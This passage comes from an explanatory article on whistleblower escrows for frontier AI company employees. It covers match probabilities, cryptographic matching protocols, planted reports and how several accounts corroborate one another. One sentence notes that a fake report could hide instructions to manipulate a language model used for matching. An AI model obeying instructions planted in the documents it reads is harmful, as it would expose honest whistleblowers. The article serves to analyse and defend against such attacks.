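The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), formerly called OAISIS, runs that directory and helps insiders individually. The directory lists lawyers and support organisations, including Psst. Insiders can also ask AIWI's expert panel, Third Opinion, a question without giving their name or sharing confidential information. Most of the frontier AI company employees AIWI surveyed didn't know whether their employer had an internal whistleblowing policy, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*. Many of them probably need basic advice before they need a partner.

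Ruth could ask an AIWI expert whether skipping a particular test was dangerous and get an answer even if she was the only person who knew it had been skipped. The expert couldn't tell her whether Omar had noticed too, but she might find out through a matching service, though only if Omar also used it.

Many insiders take neither route and go straight to a journalist. AIWI identified 16 cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which people at AI and large technology companies raised concerns anonymously through the press. Six involved OpenAI and five involved xAI, so a few companies probably have enough worried employees for matches to be possible. But each witness who goes elsewhere reduces the chance of a match in the Safe.

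### Working out the odds

Suppose that n people know about a problem and one of them makes a deposit. If each of the others deposits with probability r, and they decide independently, the chance that none of them does is (1 − r) multiplied by itself n − 1 times. The chance of finding at least one other deposit is therefore:

P(match) = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ⁻¹

If ten people witness the same misconduct and each independently has a 5% chance of depositing a report, someone who deposits one has a 37% chance (1 − 0.95⁹) of matching with at least one of the other nine. If each witness has a 20% chance of depositing, the chance of a match rises to 87%. If the service requires three reports instead of two, at least two of the other nine must also deposit, and the chance of a match is only 7% when each has a 5% chance of depositing.

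| People who know, including the depositor | Each deposits 1% of the time | 5% | 20% | 5%, threshold of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 5% | 20% | impossible |
| 5 | 4% | 19% | 59% | 1% |
| 10 | 9% | 37% | 87% | 7% |
| 30 | 25% | 77% | over 99% | 43% |

The number of witnesses matters about as much as their willingness to deposit. This is a disadvantage for employees of frontier AI companies, where few people may know about any one problem. If each witness has a 4% chance of depositing, as Callisto's figures suggest, a depositor has a 31% chance of a match when ten people know, including the depositor, but only 15% when five do. Matches would probably be less likely with a new service that few employees have heard of.

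These odds apply to someone who has already made a deposit. The chance that the problem comes to light is much lower, because somebody has to deposit first. If ten witnesses each have a 5% chance of depositing, there is a 60% chance that nobody deposits, a 32% chance that one person deposits and is not matched, and a 9% chance that two or more deposit. A service can therefore offer each user reasonable odds of a match and still miss most of the problems that its potential users know about.

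Low use can also sustain itself, because witnesses who think nobody else uses the service have no reason to deposit. When making a deposit was a slight burden for Ruth, it was worthwhile only if she saw more than a 9% chance of a match. If she and Omar are the only witnesses, she has to think he is more than 9% likely to deposit. With ten witnesses, she has to think each of the others is only about 1% likely to deposit. But if all ten believe that nobody uses the service, none of them will deposit.

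Arrieta and Crivellini Eger describe this as a network effect, in which a platform becomes more useful to each person as more people join. The effect is also a reason not to have too many matching services. If the ten witnesses were equally likely to choose either of two services that didn't compare deposits, Ruth's chance of a match would fall from 37% to 20%.

The formula assumes that people decide independently, which is often wrong. A news story or a colleague's dismissal might prompt several of them to act at once. Suppose that such an event has a 50% chance of happening, and that each witness is 10% likely to deposit if it happens and certain not to otherwise. Each witness's overall chance of depositing is still 5%, but anyone who deposits does so when the others are 10% likely to, so her chance of a match rises from 37% to 61%. A service should probably advertise when such events happen.

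### How similar do two reports have to be?

The calculation so far assumes that the service recognises a match whenever two witnesses report the same problem. Callisto comes close to doing so because its users are all trying to identify a person. Matching by name would be too broad, since two students might name different people called Michael Smith. A social media handle is unique, but if the offender changes it between reports, the reports won't match. DeTomasi accepts that Callisto will miss some offenders this way.

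A problem at a company has no unique identifier, such as a phone number, that a service can use to match reports. One engineer may describe a skipped safety test as a danger to the public, while another files it under misleading a regulator. If the ten witnesses are equally likely to choose either label, and the service compares only reports with the same label, Ruth's chance of a match falls from 37% to 20%, just as it does when the witnesses are divided between two services.

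Broad categories avoid this but produce false matches. Suppose 40 people have deposited unrelated concerns about Ruth's company, spread evenly over 20 types. The chance that at least one of them has the same type as hers is 87%. If the service also requires the same department, and there are ten departments, the chance falls to 18%.

But requiring the same department would miss some of the most useful matches. A search by department and type of concern probably wouldn't have matched Pierson, Ewbank and Bickeboeller at Boeing, because each was worried about a different part of the business. A search by company alone would have matched them, but also everyone else with a complaint about Boeing, and somebody would have had to decide which concerns were related.

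At Psst, a lawyer checks possible matches. This makes a broad search safer than it would be in an automatic system, because a false match doesn't introduce two strangers or send anything to a regulator. A false match can still lead a lawyer to open a deposit that its author expected to stay sealed unless there was a real match. This is a minor problem with 55 deposits, but with several thousand, two lawyers would have to narrow the categories or leave many possible matches unchecked.

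Letting people choose several labels would make a match more likely, because two reports would need only one label in common. Callisto does this by accepting a phone number, an email address and more than one social media account for the same offender. However, anyone who can read the tags learns a little more about the depositor from each extra label.

### When waiting is a mistake

A sealed deposit does not reduce the danger it describes. Pierson first raised his concerns at Boeing four months before the first crash. If he had made a deposit then, and nine colleagues with the same concern had each had a 5% chance per year of making one, he would have had about a 14% chance of a match before the crash. Anyone who believes that people could soon be hurt should tell someone who can act, even if that means reporting alone.

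Matches may take much longer than this. If each of the nine has a 1% chance per year of reporting, the chance of a match is 9% after one year and 36% after five. By then the witnesses may have left the company and forgotten details, and the product may have been in use for years. Deadlines for legal claims can also pass, because an unread report generally doesn't count as filing a claim.

A sole witness will never get a match, however popular the service is, and she may not realise that she is the only one. Suppose Ruth thinks it equally likely that she alone knows about the problem or that nine others do too. If each of the others has a 5% chance of depositing a report and Ruth gets no match, the probability that she is alone rises from 50% to only 61%. The lack of a match is therefore weak evidence that nobody else has noticed the problem, and no evidence that her concern was mistaken.

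Psst says nobody has to wait. Ruth can ask for a lawyer when she makes the deposit, and in December 2026 Psst aimed to reply within three business days. For anything more urgent, it gives a contact on Signal, the encrypted messaging app. AIWI also advises people to get legal help before they raise a concern, even inside the company. Psst built the Safe on the tip-line software Hush Line, whose *Submit a message to Jennifer Gibson* tells users to call the emergency services instead if they have an emergency.

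This answers most of the objection, but it depends on Ruth recognising that her concern is urgent. People use an escrow partly because they aren't sure how serious a problem is, and a lawyer who can see only the tags on a sealed deposit can't tell them if they have misjudged it. Someone in doubt should choose the immediate consultation. She probably loses little, since a lawyer who has already read her account can still recognise a similar one that arrives later.

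Most of Psst's early users chose to talk to a lawyer right away, whereas students using Callisto Campus put more than twice as many records into matching as they sent to their universities. The two groups had very different problems, but they also had different alternatives to waiting for a match. Students who didn't want to wait had to report to a university they might not trust. Employees who contact Psst can get confidential advice without reporting anything, so they have much less reason to wait for a match first.

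## Can reports be matched without anyone reading them?

At Psst, lawyers compare deposits by hand and hold a key that opens all of them, so employees must trust the lawyers to keep their deposits sealed. Since 2018 several groups of cryptographers have tried to remove the need for that trust. *Cryptography for #MeToo* (Kuykendall, Krawczyk and Rabin, 2019) explains the task with envelopes. Each accuser writes the name of the accused on the outside of an envelope and puts her own name inside. A trusted person sorts the envelopes into piles by the name on the outside and opens a pile only when it holds, say, three envelopes. That person sees the name of everyone accused and could open an envelope early. A cryptographic escrow has to do the same sorting without letting anyone do either.

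Reports can be matched without anyone reading them, but the existing designs only detect a match when two reports carry exactly the same label. This suits accusations against a named person much better than concerns about what a company is doing.

### Splitting a secret

Most of the designs use secret sharing, a method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. It splits a secret into pieces called shares. Anyone with a set number of shares can recover the secret, but any smaller number reveals nothing about it.

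Suppose the secret is 7 and any two shares should recover it. Pick a random slope, say 3, and draw the line 7 + 3x. The secret is the line's height at x = 0, and the shares are other points on the line. The arithmetic is modulo 11, so only the remainder after dividing by 11 counts.

| x | 7 + 3x | Remainder after dividing by 11 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | (1, 10) |
| 2 | 13 | 2 | (2, 2) |
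| 3 | 16 | 5 | (3, 5) |

Someone who has the shares (1, 10) and (2, 2) can work out the slope, because the height changes by 2 − 10 = −8, or 3 modulo 11, in one step. The height at x = 0 is therefore 10 − 3 = 7. The shares (1, 10) and (3, 5) work equally well, because the height changes by −5, or 6 modulo 11, over two steps, so the slope is again 3.

Someone who has only (1, 10) can't narrow down the secret at all. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 10. If it were 1, the slope would be 9, and so on, with exactly one slope for each of the eleven possible secrets. All the slopes were equally likely, so all the secrets are still equally likely. A scheme that requires three shares uses a random parabola instead of a line, since two points don't determine a parabola.

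### Callisto's 2018 protocol

Normally, someone who knows the secret hands out the shares. Nobody can do this for two survivors of the same offender, because neither knows the other exists. *Callisto* (Rajan, Qin and colleagues, 2018) avoids this problem by calculating the line from the offender's identity, so everyone who names the same person gets a point on the same line.

Suppose a student enters her attacker's phone number. With the help of a separate key server, her browser turns the number into a long, random-looking value that is the same every time that number is entered. From this value the browser calculates a slope, a secret and a label. The slope and the secret define a line, and her account ID determines which point on it is hers. If the secret were 7 and the slope 3, the line would be 7 + 3x, and an ID of x = 1 would give her the point (1, 10). This example uses arithmetic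 modulo 11, while the real system uses a 78-digit prime.

Her browser then encrypts her report with a new random key, and encrypts that key with the line's secret. It puts the encrypted key and her point inside another layer of encryption, which only Callisto's legal options counsellor can remove. The database stores all of this next to the label, but its operator can't read the report. The counsellor can't read it either, because under the outer layer there is only one point, which isn't enough to recover the secret.

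Months later, a second student enters the same phone number. Her browser calculates the same line and the same label, but her ID gives x = 2, so her point is (2, 2). The database regularly searches for equal labels and finds the pair. The counsellor can now remove both outer layers, draw the line through the two points, recover the secret and decrypt both reports. If the first student had reported the same person twice, her ID would have given the same point both times, and the counsellor could not have decrypted the reports.

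The protocol is also designed to handle sabotage. Someone could alter the code in their own browser to submit a false point, which would give the wrong line when combined with a real one. The counsellor's software therefore tries different pairs of points until one produces a key that works.

Outside lawyers hold the keys that open reports. No Callisto employee ever holds one, so a court that ordered Callisto to hand over its data would get only encrypted text.

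### Why guessable names need a key server

A US phone number has ten digits, so there are at most ten billion. If browsers calculated the label with a public formula, anyone who stole the database could calculate the label for every possible phone number and see who had been accused. At a million numbers per second, this would take less than three hours.

The key server prevents this by adding its own secret key to the calculation. It works on a disguised version of the phone number, so its operator never sees the number. Cryptographers call this an oblivious pseudorandom function. A thief who has the database has to send every guess to the key server, which can limit how many it processes. If it allowed 100 a day, trying every phone number would take more than 270,000 years.

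Someone who stole the server's key could make unlimited guesses, so Rajan and colleagues split the key between two servers with different administrators. They also back it up, because if it were lost, no new report could be matched to an old one.

But limiting guesses doesn't stop someone who needs only one, such as an offender who knows their own phone number and wants to find out whether anyone has reported them. Kuykendall and colleagues point out that a user working with whoever runs the database could calculate the label for that number and count the reports that carry it. A dishonest counsellor with access to the database could also open a lone report about anyone whose number she guessed, because the correct phone number gives the line's secret directly, without a second point.

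This is a serious problem for whistleblowing, because a company's name and a type of concern are far easier to guess than a phone number. If a service had 20 types of concern, an employer would need only 20 guesses to check every label its staff could have used.

### Dividing the work among several servers

In *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* (2018), Arun, Kate and colleagues argue that no single organisation can win every witness's trust. They propose that several independent organisations each run a server.

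Each server gets a share of a report's label and a share of the key that opens the report. The servers can use a technique called multi-party computation to check together whether two labels are equal, without revealing the labels to any server. A group of fewer than half the servers can't read a report or identify its author, even if they combine all their data.

Secure Allegation Escrows also let each person choose a threshold, an option Ayres and Unkovic had considered and rejected for allegations. Arun and colleagues think one or two allies may not be much better than none against an employer or a government, and suggest that a threshold of 50 or even 5,000 could suit some people. That makes sense for corruption that thousands of people have seen. But if only ten people at an AI company know about a skipped safety test, anyone who chooses a threshold of 50 will never be matched. Rajan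 and colleagues kept Callisto's threshold at two, partly because they thought it unreasonable to ask someone in distress to pick a number with nothing to base it on.

Letting people choose their own threshold also creates a loophole. An employer that controlled one of the servers could file a fake report with a threshold of 5,000 and see which real reports matched it, knowing that the fake would never be opened. Arun and colleagues close the loophole by sorting reports into numbered buckets according to how many more matching reports each is waiting for. The servers compare reports only within a bucket.

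Suppose three employees have reported the same fraud, with thresholds of 2, 3 and 5 people, including themselves. Their reports go into buckets 1, 2 and 4, so the servers haven't yet matched them. A fourth employee then reports the fraud with a threshold of 3. Bucket 2 now holds two reports, and the servers match them. Each of the two needs only one more, so the servers copy the pair into bucket 1, where they match the report with a threshold of 2. All three employees set thresholds of 3 or less, so their reports open. The employee with a threshold of 5 keeps waiting. The employer's fake report would be in bucket 4,999, probably alone.

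Arun and colleagues built a prototype and ran it on up to nine servers, in cities from Virginia to Mumbai. Registering a user's key took tens of seconds, mostly because of the distance between the servers. Using a million simulated reports, they showed that the size of the database makes almost no difference to the time a new report takes. The prototype could process only a few reports a minute, but Psst received 55 deposits in its first year, so speed is unlikely to limit such a system.

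WhoToo, a protocol designed by Kuykendall and colleagues, hides more from the servers. It stores the accused as an encrypted polynomial, an expression that equals zero at the number standing for each accused person. If person 1 has two reports against them and person 2 has one, the polynomial is (x − 1)²(x − 2). Its derivative is (x − 1)(3x − 5), which is zero at 1 but not at 2. The servers can check whether the derivative is zero at an accused person's number while everything is still encrypted, which tells them whether somebody has reached a threshold of two. This derivative is also zero at 5/3, which stands for nobody, so WhoToo first multiplies the polynomial by a random polynomial to make such false alarms extremely unlikely. For a threshold of three, the servers use the second derivative.

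Before a match, WhoToo's server operators can see only the total number of reports, unless too many of the servers are corrupt. In Secure Allegation Escrows, operators can see every report's threshold and sometimes that two reports match before either is ready to open. But WhoToo has one threshold for everyone, and each new report takes longer to process as the database grows. Arun and colleagues object that someone could bring WhoToo to a halt with junk reports. Kuykendall and colleagues estimated that WhoToo would be fast enough to use, but they didn't build it.

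In *You Share Because We Care*, Koti, Kukkala and Patra found ways to exploit what the servers can see in Secure Allegation Escrows. Their own system lets people choose a threshold and keeps it secret, though its processing time also grows with the number of reports. It lets people change or delete a report, which Arun and colleagues couldn't always allow because someone could file a fake report to look for real ones and then delete the evidence.

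### The Rendezvous Protocol

In 2025, Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab built a prototype for Psst called the Rendezvous Protocol. Suppose Ruth uses it to report a skipped safety test. Her device encrypts the report so that only the recipient, Psst in this case, can decrypt it. It then splits the encrypted report into fragments and sends each one to a different server. She tags the report with the company's name and a type of concern. The servers hold their fragments until the number of reports with the same tags reaches a threshold set by the recipient.

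When Omar sends a report with the same tags, each server separately forwards its fragments to Psst. Once a quorum (the minimum number of servers needed) has forwarded them, Psst's computer reassembles the two reports and decrypts them. With three servers and a quorum of two, the fragments would work like the three shares of the number 7. A single server could release its fragment early without revealing anything, or withhold it without blocking the match. Trapp says the recipient can also tell which server has misbehaved.

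Callisto's protocol enforces the threshold by having the second report supply the missing part of the key, whereas the Rendezvous servers already hold everything needed to reassemble Ruth's report and just follow a rule about when to release it. Guessing her tags therefore doesn't help anyone decrypt it. But Psst and a quorum of the servers could agree to break the rule and open her report before anyone else had come forward. If Psst ran most of the servers, Ruth would have to trust it as much as she does now. The protocol is only an improvement if independent organisations agree to run the servers, and keep running them for as long as deposits have to wait.

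According to Trapp, outsiders can't tell whether one person or many have raised the same issue. But the servers sort reports by tag and have to count them, so anyone who runs or breaks into a server could learn from the tags that somebody has reported an AI safety problem at a particular company. At a small company, this alone might prompt a search for the source.

### Secure hardware

Another approach is to let a computer read the reports but stop its owner from seeing them. A trusted execution environment is a sealed-off part of a processor that even the machine's administrator can't see inside. Ruth's device could check which program was running there before sending her report. The program could then compare the reports in readable form and release only those that matched. This is much simpler than doing arithmetic on shares, and the program can use any matching rule.

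Depositors would have to trust the processor's manufacturer, and Trapp notes that some manufacturers have a history of security flaws. She suggests combining processors from several manufacturers with the Rendezvous Protocol, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose everything. Applied Social Media Lab's *Identity Verification and Collective Safety with Psst* adds that whistleblowers could then verify that a server is following the protocol.

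Rajan and colleagues criticise EConfidante, an earlier escrow built on secure hardware. It sent reports to the authorities automatically, with no human judging when to do so, and it stored them on a blockchain, where nobody could delete them. Its designers could have chosen differently on both points. Software updates caused a problem that is harder to fix. As Rajan and colleagues understand the design, each new version created a new key, so reports from before the update could no longer be matched with later ones.

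### What happens if the operators collude?

| Design | What one corrupt operator can see | Who could open a lone report |
|---|---|---|
| Callisto (2018) | How many reports share a label, or who is reporting and when | A counsellor with access to the database who guesses the offender's identifier |
| Secure Allegation Escrows | Thresholds and some early matches | A majority of the servers |
| WhoToo | The total number of reports | A majority of the servers, at its strictest setting |
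| Rendezvous Protocol | The company and the type of concern | The recipient and a quorum of servers |
| Secure hardware | Nothing, unless the processor has a flaw | Anyone who can break into the processor |

These protections do little good if the operators aren't independent. Kuykendall and colleagues suggest that at a university, the student government, the school's own services and outside advocacy groups could each run a server. For employees of technology companies, the equivalents might be a union, a press freedom group and a law school. A majority of the operators could collude without depositors noticing. *Collusion-Deterrent Threshold Information Escrow* (Mangipudi, Lu and colleagues, 2023) studies how to deter this.

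Rajan and colleagues objected to spreading trust so widely for a different reason. People tend to trust someone they can hold accountable, and it is hard to say who is to blame when a group of organisations fails. Rajan's team preferred a single nonprofit with no ties to the places where the assaults happened. This is reasonable for Callisto, whose users mostly fear one offender. An employee with a concern about one of the world's richest companies has more reason to worry that somebody will pressure the nonprofit.

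### Planted reports

Encryption can't stop someone from filing a fake report to force a match. If the threshold is two, one fake is enough to open an honest report, and if it is three, the attacker needs two fakes. Kuykendall and colleagues give the example of Bob, who asks two friends to accuse him so he can find out whether anyone else already has.

Fake reports were especially easy to file under Callisto's 2018 protocol because it didn't tie a report to its author. One user could submit reports under invented identities or another user's identity. To guard against this, Rajan and colleagues relied on inviting only certain people to join and on counsellors to notice anything suspicious after a match.

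WhoToo and Secure Allegation Escrows make people register under their real identity before they report. WhoToo uses a group signature, which proves that a registered user wrote the report without showing which one. If the report reaches its threshold, the servers can jointly trace the signature to its author. WhoToo also rejects a second report by the same person about the same target. Koti and colleagues note that Secure Allegation Escrows don't check for this, so one registered user could file two reports to open someone else's honest report that has a threshold of three.

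The risk of being traced might well deter Bob's friends, who would have to explain why they had made a false accusation. It would probably deter an employer less. A manager could ask a loyal employee to report a vague worry about safety testing, and if anyone traced the report, the employee could say she had meant it. The employer could also cover every possibility with little effort. With 20 types of concern and a threshold of two, 20 fake reports, one for each type, would match any real report about the company.

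How much an employer learns by planting a report depends on who receives the matched reports. If the system sent them to everyone who filed one, the employer would get the honest report as well. At Callisto and Psst, where someone checks the match first, the employer would learn at most that another report exists, and not even that if the lawyer became suspicious and never called. The best defence against planted reports is therefore a person who reads them, although the cryptography was supposed to make that person unnecessary. The cryptography can still ensure that nobody reads a report until it at least appears to match another.

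### When two honest reports use different words

The four cryptographic designs all test whether two labels are identical. Arun and colleagues chose this test because it is simple and unambiguous, and a false match could expose someone too early. But if Ruth tagged the skipped test as "AI safety" and Omar tagged it as "fraud" because a regulator was misled, none of the four designs would match their reports.

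For example, the sample labels that Arun and colleagues propose separate fraud of less than $1,000 from larger frauds, so two employees who saw different invoices from the same scheme might easily choose different labels. WhoToo's users can partly get around this by filing a separate accusation for each name that an offender uses.

A language model could read both accounts and recognise that they describe the same skipped test. But it would need readable text, so whoever ran the model could read the reports too, unless it ran inside secure hardware. It would also make mistakes, and these would grow much faster than the number of reports, because each report has to be compared with every other. With 55 reports there are 1,485 pairs, and a model that wrongly matched one pair in 1,000 would produce one or two false matches. With 1,000 reports it would produce about 500. Comparing only reports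 about the same company would greatly reduce the number of false matches.

Arun and colleagues point out that with looser matching, it may be unclear whether three people who each asked for a threshold of three have reached it. Ruth's report about the test may resemble Omar's about the regulator, and Omar's may resemble a third, by Lena, about misleading investors, while Ruth's and Lena's have almost nothing in common. Matching only identical labels avoids this problem, because if Ruth's label equals Omar's and Omar's equals Lena's, then Ruth's equals Lena's too.

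Planted reports would also become more dangerous. Someone could write a fake report vague enough to resemble many real ones, or hide instructions in it to manipulate the model.

As a compromise, a small model on Ruth's device could read her account and suggest a standard tag before anything is encrypted. Nobody else would see the text, and the servers could still check whether two tags were identical. This would work only if the model usually suggested the same tag to Ruth and Omar, and testing that would require real disclosures, which are hard to get.

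### Proving employment without giving a name

WhoToo and Secure Allegation Escrows both need somebody to confirm who their users are. Arun and colleagues suggest that a company could ask employees to register when they join, since anyone who registered just after an incident would attract attention. A company has little reason to do this if employees might report its own conduct. Rajan and colleagues also object that whoever handles registration would know who was likely to be using the service.

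The Applied Social Media Lab therefore built three prototypes that work without the employer's help. They let people prove to Psst, or to another recipient such as a journalist, that they are connected to an organisation without giving their name. The first relies on the network the person is using, the second on a website that has already verified their work email address, and the third on the digital signature that an employer's mail server adds to outgoing messages.

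Each of these methods can fail. Visitors and contractors may use a company's network, and small organisations often don't have a network that outsiders can recognise. The website method works for former employees only if they verified their work address before they left. Two of the methods also use the employer's own network or email. The lab designed them to look like ordinary activity, but an employer that knew about them might still look for traces.

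Even a valid proof doesn't show that the person could know about the problem they report. A receptionist and a safety researcher at the same company could present the same proof, although only the researcher could know whether a test had been skipped. The proof could also state the person's team, but this would make them easier to identify.

An anonymous proof also doesn't necessarily show that two reports come from two people. An employee who could prove her connection once through the network and again through her email might file two reports and match with herself. Preventing this requires giving each person only one credential, so someone usually has to know who has already received one.

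Trapp says that, in Psst's experience, there is relatively little risk of outsiders posing as employees of large technology companies and government agencies, and that lawyers or journalists would filter out any false reports later. This is a fair answer about outsiders, but someone who files a planted report for an employer may really work there, and would pass every one of these checks.

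## When are several accounts stronger evidence than one?

Whether several accounts of the same concern are stronger evidence than one depends on what each person saw and how they know it. Two engineers who each watched the same test fail can corroborate each other because their accounts have independent sources. People who saw different parts of a problem can give a more complete account together, which may reveal something that none of them knew alone.

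### Putting the pieces together

Suppose Ruth, Omar and Lena work in different departments of an AI company. Ruth, a safety researcher, knows that a new model failed a test of whether it would help with cyberattacks. Omar, who plans product launches, knows that managers refused to move the launch date. Lena, who deals with governments, knows that the company told a regulator the model had passed every test.

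None of them has much to report alone. Models often fail tests before developers fix them, most products have a launch date, and Lena has no reason to think the regulator heard anything untrue. Together, they have evidence that the company misled a regulator to avoid a delay. The obvious next question is whether the person who wrote to the regulator had seen Ruth's result.

A more complete allegation is more serious but not more certain. If each account has a 90% chance of being right, and any errors are independent, the chance that all three are right is 73%. The claim that the company told the regulator something false has an 81% chance of being right, because it needs only Ruth's and Lena's accounts. Omar's account supplies a motive. A group should keep its central claim separate from the context, or a mistake about the launch date could discredit everything else.

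### Confirming the same fact

Suppose several people report that the company skipped a safety test. An investigator initially thinks there is a 10% chance that this is true, or odds of 1 to 9. If an employee is four times as likely to report it when it is true as when it is false, each independent report multiplies the odds by four.

| Reports | Odds that the allegation is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
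| None | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| One | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| Two independent | 16 to 9 | 64% |
| Three independent | 64 to 9 | 88% |
| Two, but one person only repeats the other | 4 to 9 | 31% |

The 10% starting point is only an illustration, and real figures are hard to find. Lee and Suen (2020), in *Credibility of Crime Allegations*, cite estimates that from 1.5% to 90% of sexual assault reports are false.

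An investigator often can't tell whether a second report is independent. Suppose 40% of employees would report that the test was skipped if it was, and 10% would if it wasn't. Ruth has reported it, and there is a 50% chance that Omar is just repeating what she told him. His report raises the probability that the test was skipped from 31% to only 36%, because he might well have made it even if the test wasn't skipped. Similarly, a letter with many signatures and few specifics may contain only one person's knowledge.

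Two people can also be honest, never speak to each other, and still share a source. If Ruth and Omar read the same dashboard, and it wrongly showed that a test hadn't run, they will both be wrong. Similarly, two copies of an email make it more likely that the email is genuine, but no more likely that its contents are true.

The number of people who stayed silent matters too. If ten people would have known about the skipped test and only two report it, the silence of the other eight lowers the probability from 64% to 6%, below the investigator's starting estimate. But this assumes that 40% of people who know about a problem report it. If only 4% do, and 1% would make the same report falsely, the probability is still 58%. Silence is therefore weak evidence against a report in a workplace where people are afraid to speak.

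A matching detail can add more evidence than another witness. Ayres and Unkovic give the example of several students who separately deposit complaints that the same professor hugged them inappropriately. The similarity is strong evidence if none of them knew about the others. Suppose Ruth and Omar both mention that a manager cancelled the test during a call on a Thursday evening. If two true accounts would share such a detail 80% of the time and two false ones 5% of the time, the match multiplies the odds that the accounts are true by 16, raising the probability from 64% to 97%. The match would add almost nothing if Ruth and Omar had already talked about the call.

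### What happens when the witnesses meet

Employees who try to make their accounts match can damage the independence that makes two accounts valuable. Suppose Ruth remembers that the model failed seven tests and Omar remembers four. They talk, Omar decides that Ruth is probably right, and a month later he sincerely remembers seven. Psychologists call this memory conformity. If the real number was four, the company can show that both witnesses are wrong about the same thing, which looks worse than one witness being wrong.

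Someone can influence a witness without passing on any facts. Ayres and Unkovic note that hearing about an earlier accusation can lead people to reinterpret what happened to them, rightly or wrongly, and an investigator can't easily tell whether a witness has realised something true or been swayed by suggestion. If a lawyer tells Omar that a colleague is worried about safety testing, that alone gives him a reason to see an ordinary delay as part of a cover-up.

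Shared wording causes a different problem. Two people who edit each other's statements, or ask the same lawyer to draft them, often end up with the same phrases. Their memories may be unaffected, but a reader will suspect that one person wrote both accounts. An employer can also accuse them of colluding, and the charge is plausible because they met. It is more plausible if they share a grievance, such as having both missed a promotion.

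The most useful precaution is for each person to write a dated statement before they are introduced. A sealed deposit works if the service records when it arrived, since a date Ruth typed herself would prove little. If she remembers more after meeting Omar, she should add it separately and explain what prompted the memory. The original statement then shows what she believed before the meeting, though it doesn't show that she was right or that nobody had influenced her earlier. She and Omar may have heard the same rumour at lunch months before either contacted the service.

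An interviewer can test the statements by speaking to Ruth and Omar separately. Both should get the same open questions, such as who was in the room and how they learned the result, and neither should be told what the other said. Small differences are normal and can be reassuring, because honest people rarely remember an event identically. But an interviewer who has already heard Ruth's account may unintentionally steer Omar towards it. A second interviewer who hasn't read her account would reduce this risk, though providing one would be hard for a service like Psst, which has only two lawyers.

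Documents don't depend on memory, so a test log could settle whether the model failed four tests or seven. But a log can mislead if it leaves out a later test that the model passed, and documents can also be fake. According to GIJN, Sandrine Rigaud, a former editor-in-chief of the journalism network Forbidden Stories, told a webinar that AI makes it easier to forge convincing leaks. A witness who can explain where a document came from and what its abbreviations mean is therefore valuable, even if the document seems self-explanatory.

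These precautions work best in a particular order. Employees need to share what they know to make a report complete, but their accounts must be independent to corroborate each other. Ruth and Omar can do both if they give separate statements and interviews before comparing notes to work out what they are missing. Once they have compared notes, they can no longer give independent accounts.

### How reporters handle several sources

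When two people tell a journalist the same story, the journalist has to find out how each person knows it and whether one heard it from the other. Two employees who describe a meeting they both attended can corroborate each other, but two who heard about it from the same manager count as one source. The journalist can also ask each employee for details the other hasn't mentioned and look for records that would contradict both accounts.

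Journalists sometimes act as an informal escrow. Lee and Suen note that the New York Times gathered allegations from multiple women before publishing its October 2017 story about the film producer Harvey Weinstein. None of them had to accuse him publicly until the newspaper had corroboration. Unlike an escrow that opens at a fixed threshold, a reporter can keep asking questions, and can decide that two weak accounts aren't enough or that one account supported by good documents is enough.

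Rigaud says that facts are easier to check with a source like Mark MacGann, who was ready to help journalists understand and verify the Uber records, but that such sources are the exception. She also wants journalists to be open about where a leak came from, so that readers can assess it. This is difficult when whistleblowers want to remain anonymous, as the vast majority of Psst's new clients do. If a report describes its sources only as "two employees", readers can't judge whether the two are independent and have to trust that the reporter checked.

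### Why the order of reports matters

Investigators may also refuse to act on one account. In 2008 a boy accused Jerry Sandusky, a former college football coach, of sexual abuse. According to Lee and Suen, Pennsylvania's attorney general told the boy that the authorities needed more victims before they could charge Sandusky. Police arrested him only after a witness reported another incident in 2010.

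The economists Lee and Suen modelled how people behave when they know that one report won't be enough. Their model has one accused person and two periods. In each period, he may harm someone if he is guilty, or someone with a grudge may consider lying about him if he is innocent. Victims and liars gain equally from an arrest, and reporting is equally burdensome for both groups, though the burden varies from person to person. They differ only in how likely they think it is that someone else is in their position. Victims think this more likely than liars do, because offenders tend to repeat their crimes.

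Anyone who sees no earlier report can speak up now or wait. Waiting avoids a wasted effort if there is nobody else to come forward. Speaking up may prompt another person to report, because a second report is certain to lead to an arrest and so is always worth making. Lee and Suen call this the encouragement effect. Victims have more reason than liars to think there is someone to encourage, so the effect is stronger for them and they are more likely to go first.

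For example, suppose a victim thinks there is a 60% chance of another victim, a liar thinks there is a 20% chance of another liar, and neither minds a delay. Lee and Suen's equations then imply that 45% of victims and 17% of liars report immediately. Suppose also that a guilty person is as likely to have a victim as an innocent person is to have someone with a grudge against them, and that the accused has a 10% chance of being guilty before anyone reports.

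| What the authorities see | How many times likelier if he is guilty | Chance that he is guilty |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt report | 2.0 | 19% |
| Two prompt reports | 7.9 | 47% |
| A prompt report, then a delayed one about an earlier incident | 5.2 | 37% |
| Two sealed reports released by an escrow | 3.0 | 25% |

The delayed report is less convincing because liars are more likely to wait until someone else has reported first. It still raises the chance of guilt from 19% to 37%. Honest people can also have reasons to delay that have little to do with whether anyone else has reported. Lee and Suen acknowledge that reporting workplace harassment can be much less risky for someone who has left the firm, and an engineer might likewise wait until she has another job.

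Two sealed reports are even weaker evidence. Lee and Suen assume that depositing a report takes almost no effort, so every victim and every liar does it at once, and the authorities can no longer learn anything from who was willing to go first. "Once you seal an allegation, you kill the encouragement effect," Lee says in *Breaking the silence* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the research.

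In the example, if a guilty person has two victims, sealing the reports raises the chance that both end up reporting from 70% to 100%. If two people have grudges against an innocent person, it raises the chance that both accuse him from 31% to 100%. An escrow therefore uncovers more real offenders but also produces more false matches. It can backfire if the authorities act only when the chance of guilt is at least 30%. Two sealed reports are then not enough, so nobody has a reason to deposit one, although the same authorities would act on two open reports, even if one was late.

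This is a good reason not to treat a match as proof, but it is a weaker objection to matching whistleblowers. The model covers only what someone can infer from the fact that two people have complained, and its reports contain no details. Ruth can name the test, the date and the people present, and an investigator can check all three. Sealing also keeps those details independent, so it is strong corroboration if Omar separately mentions the same call on a Thursday evening. The model also assumes that lying is no riskier than telling the truth. Lee and Suen show that accusations become more credible if liars fear discovery, and less so if liars can profit without an arrest.

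### When a rule demands two accusers

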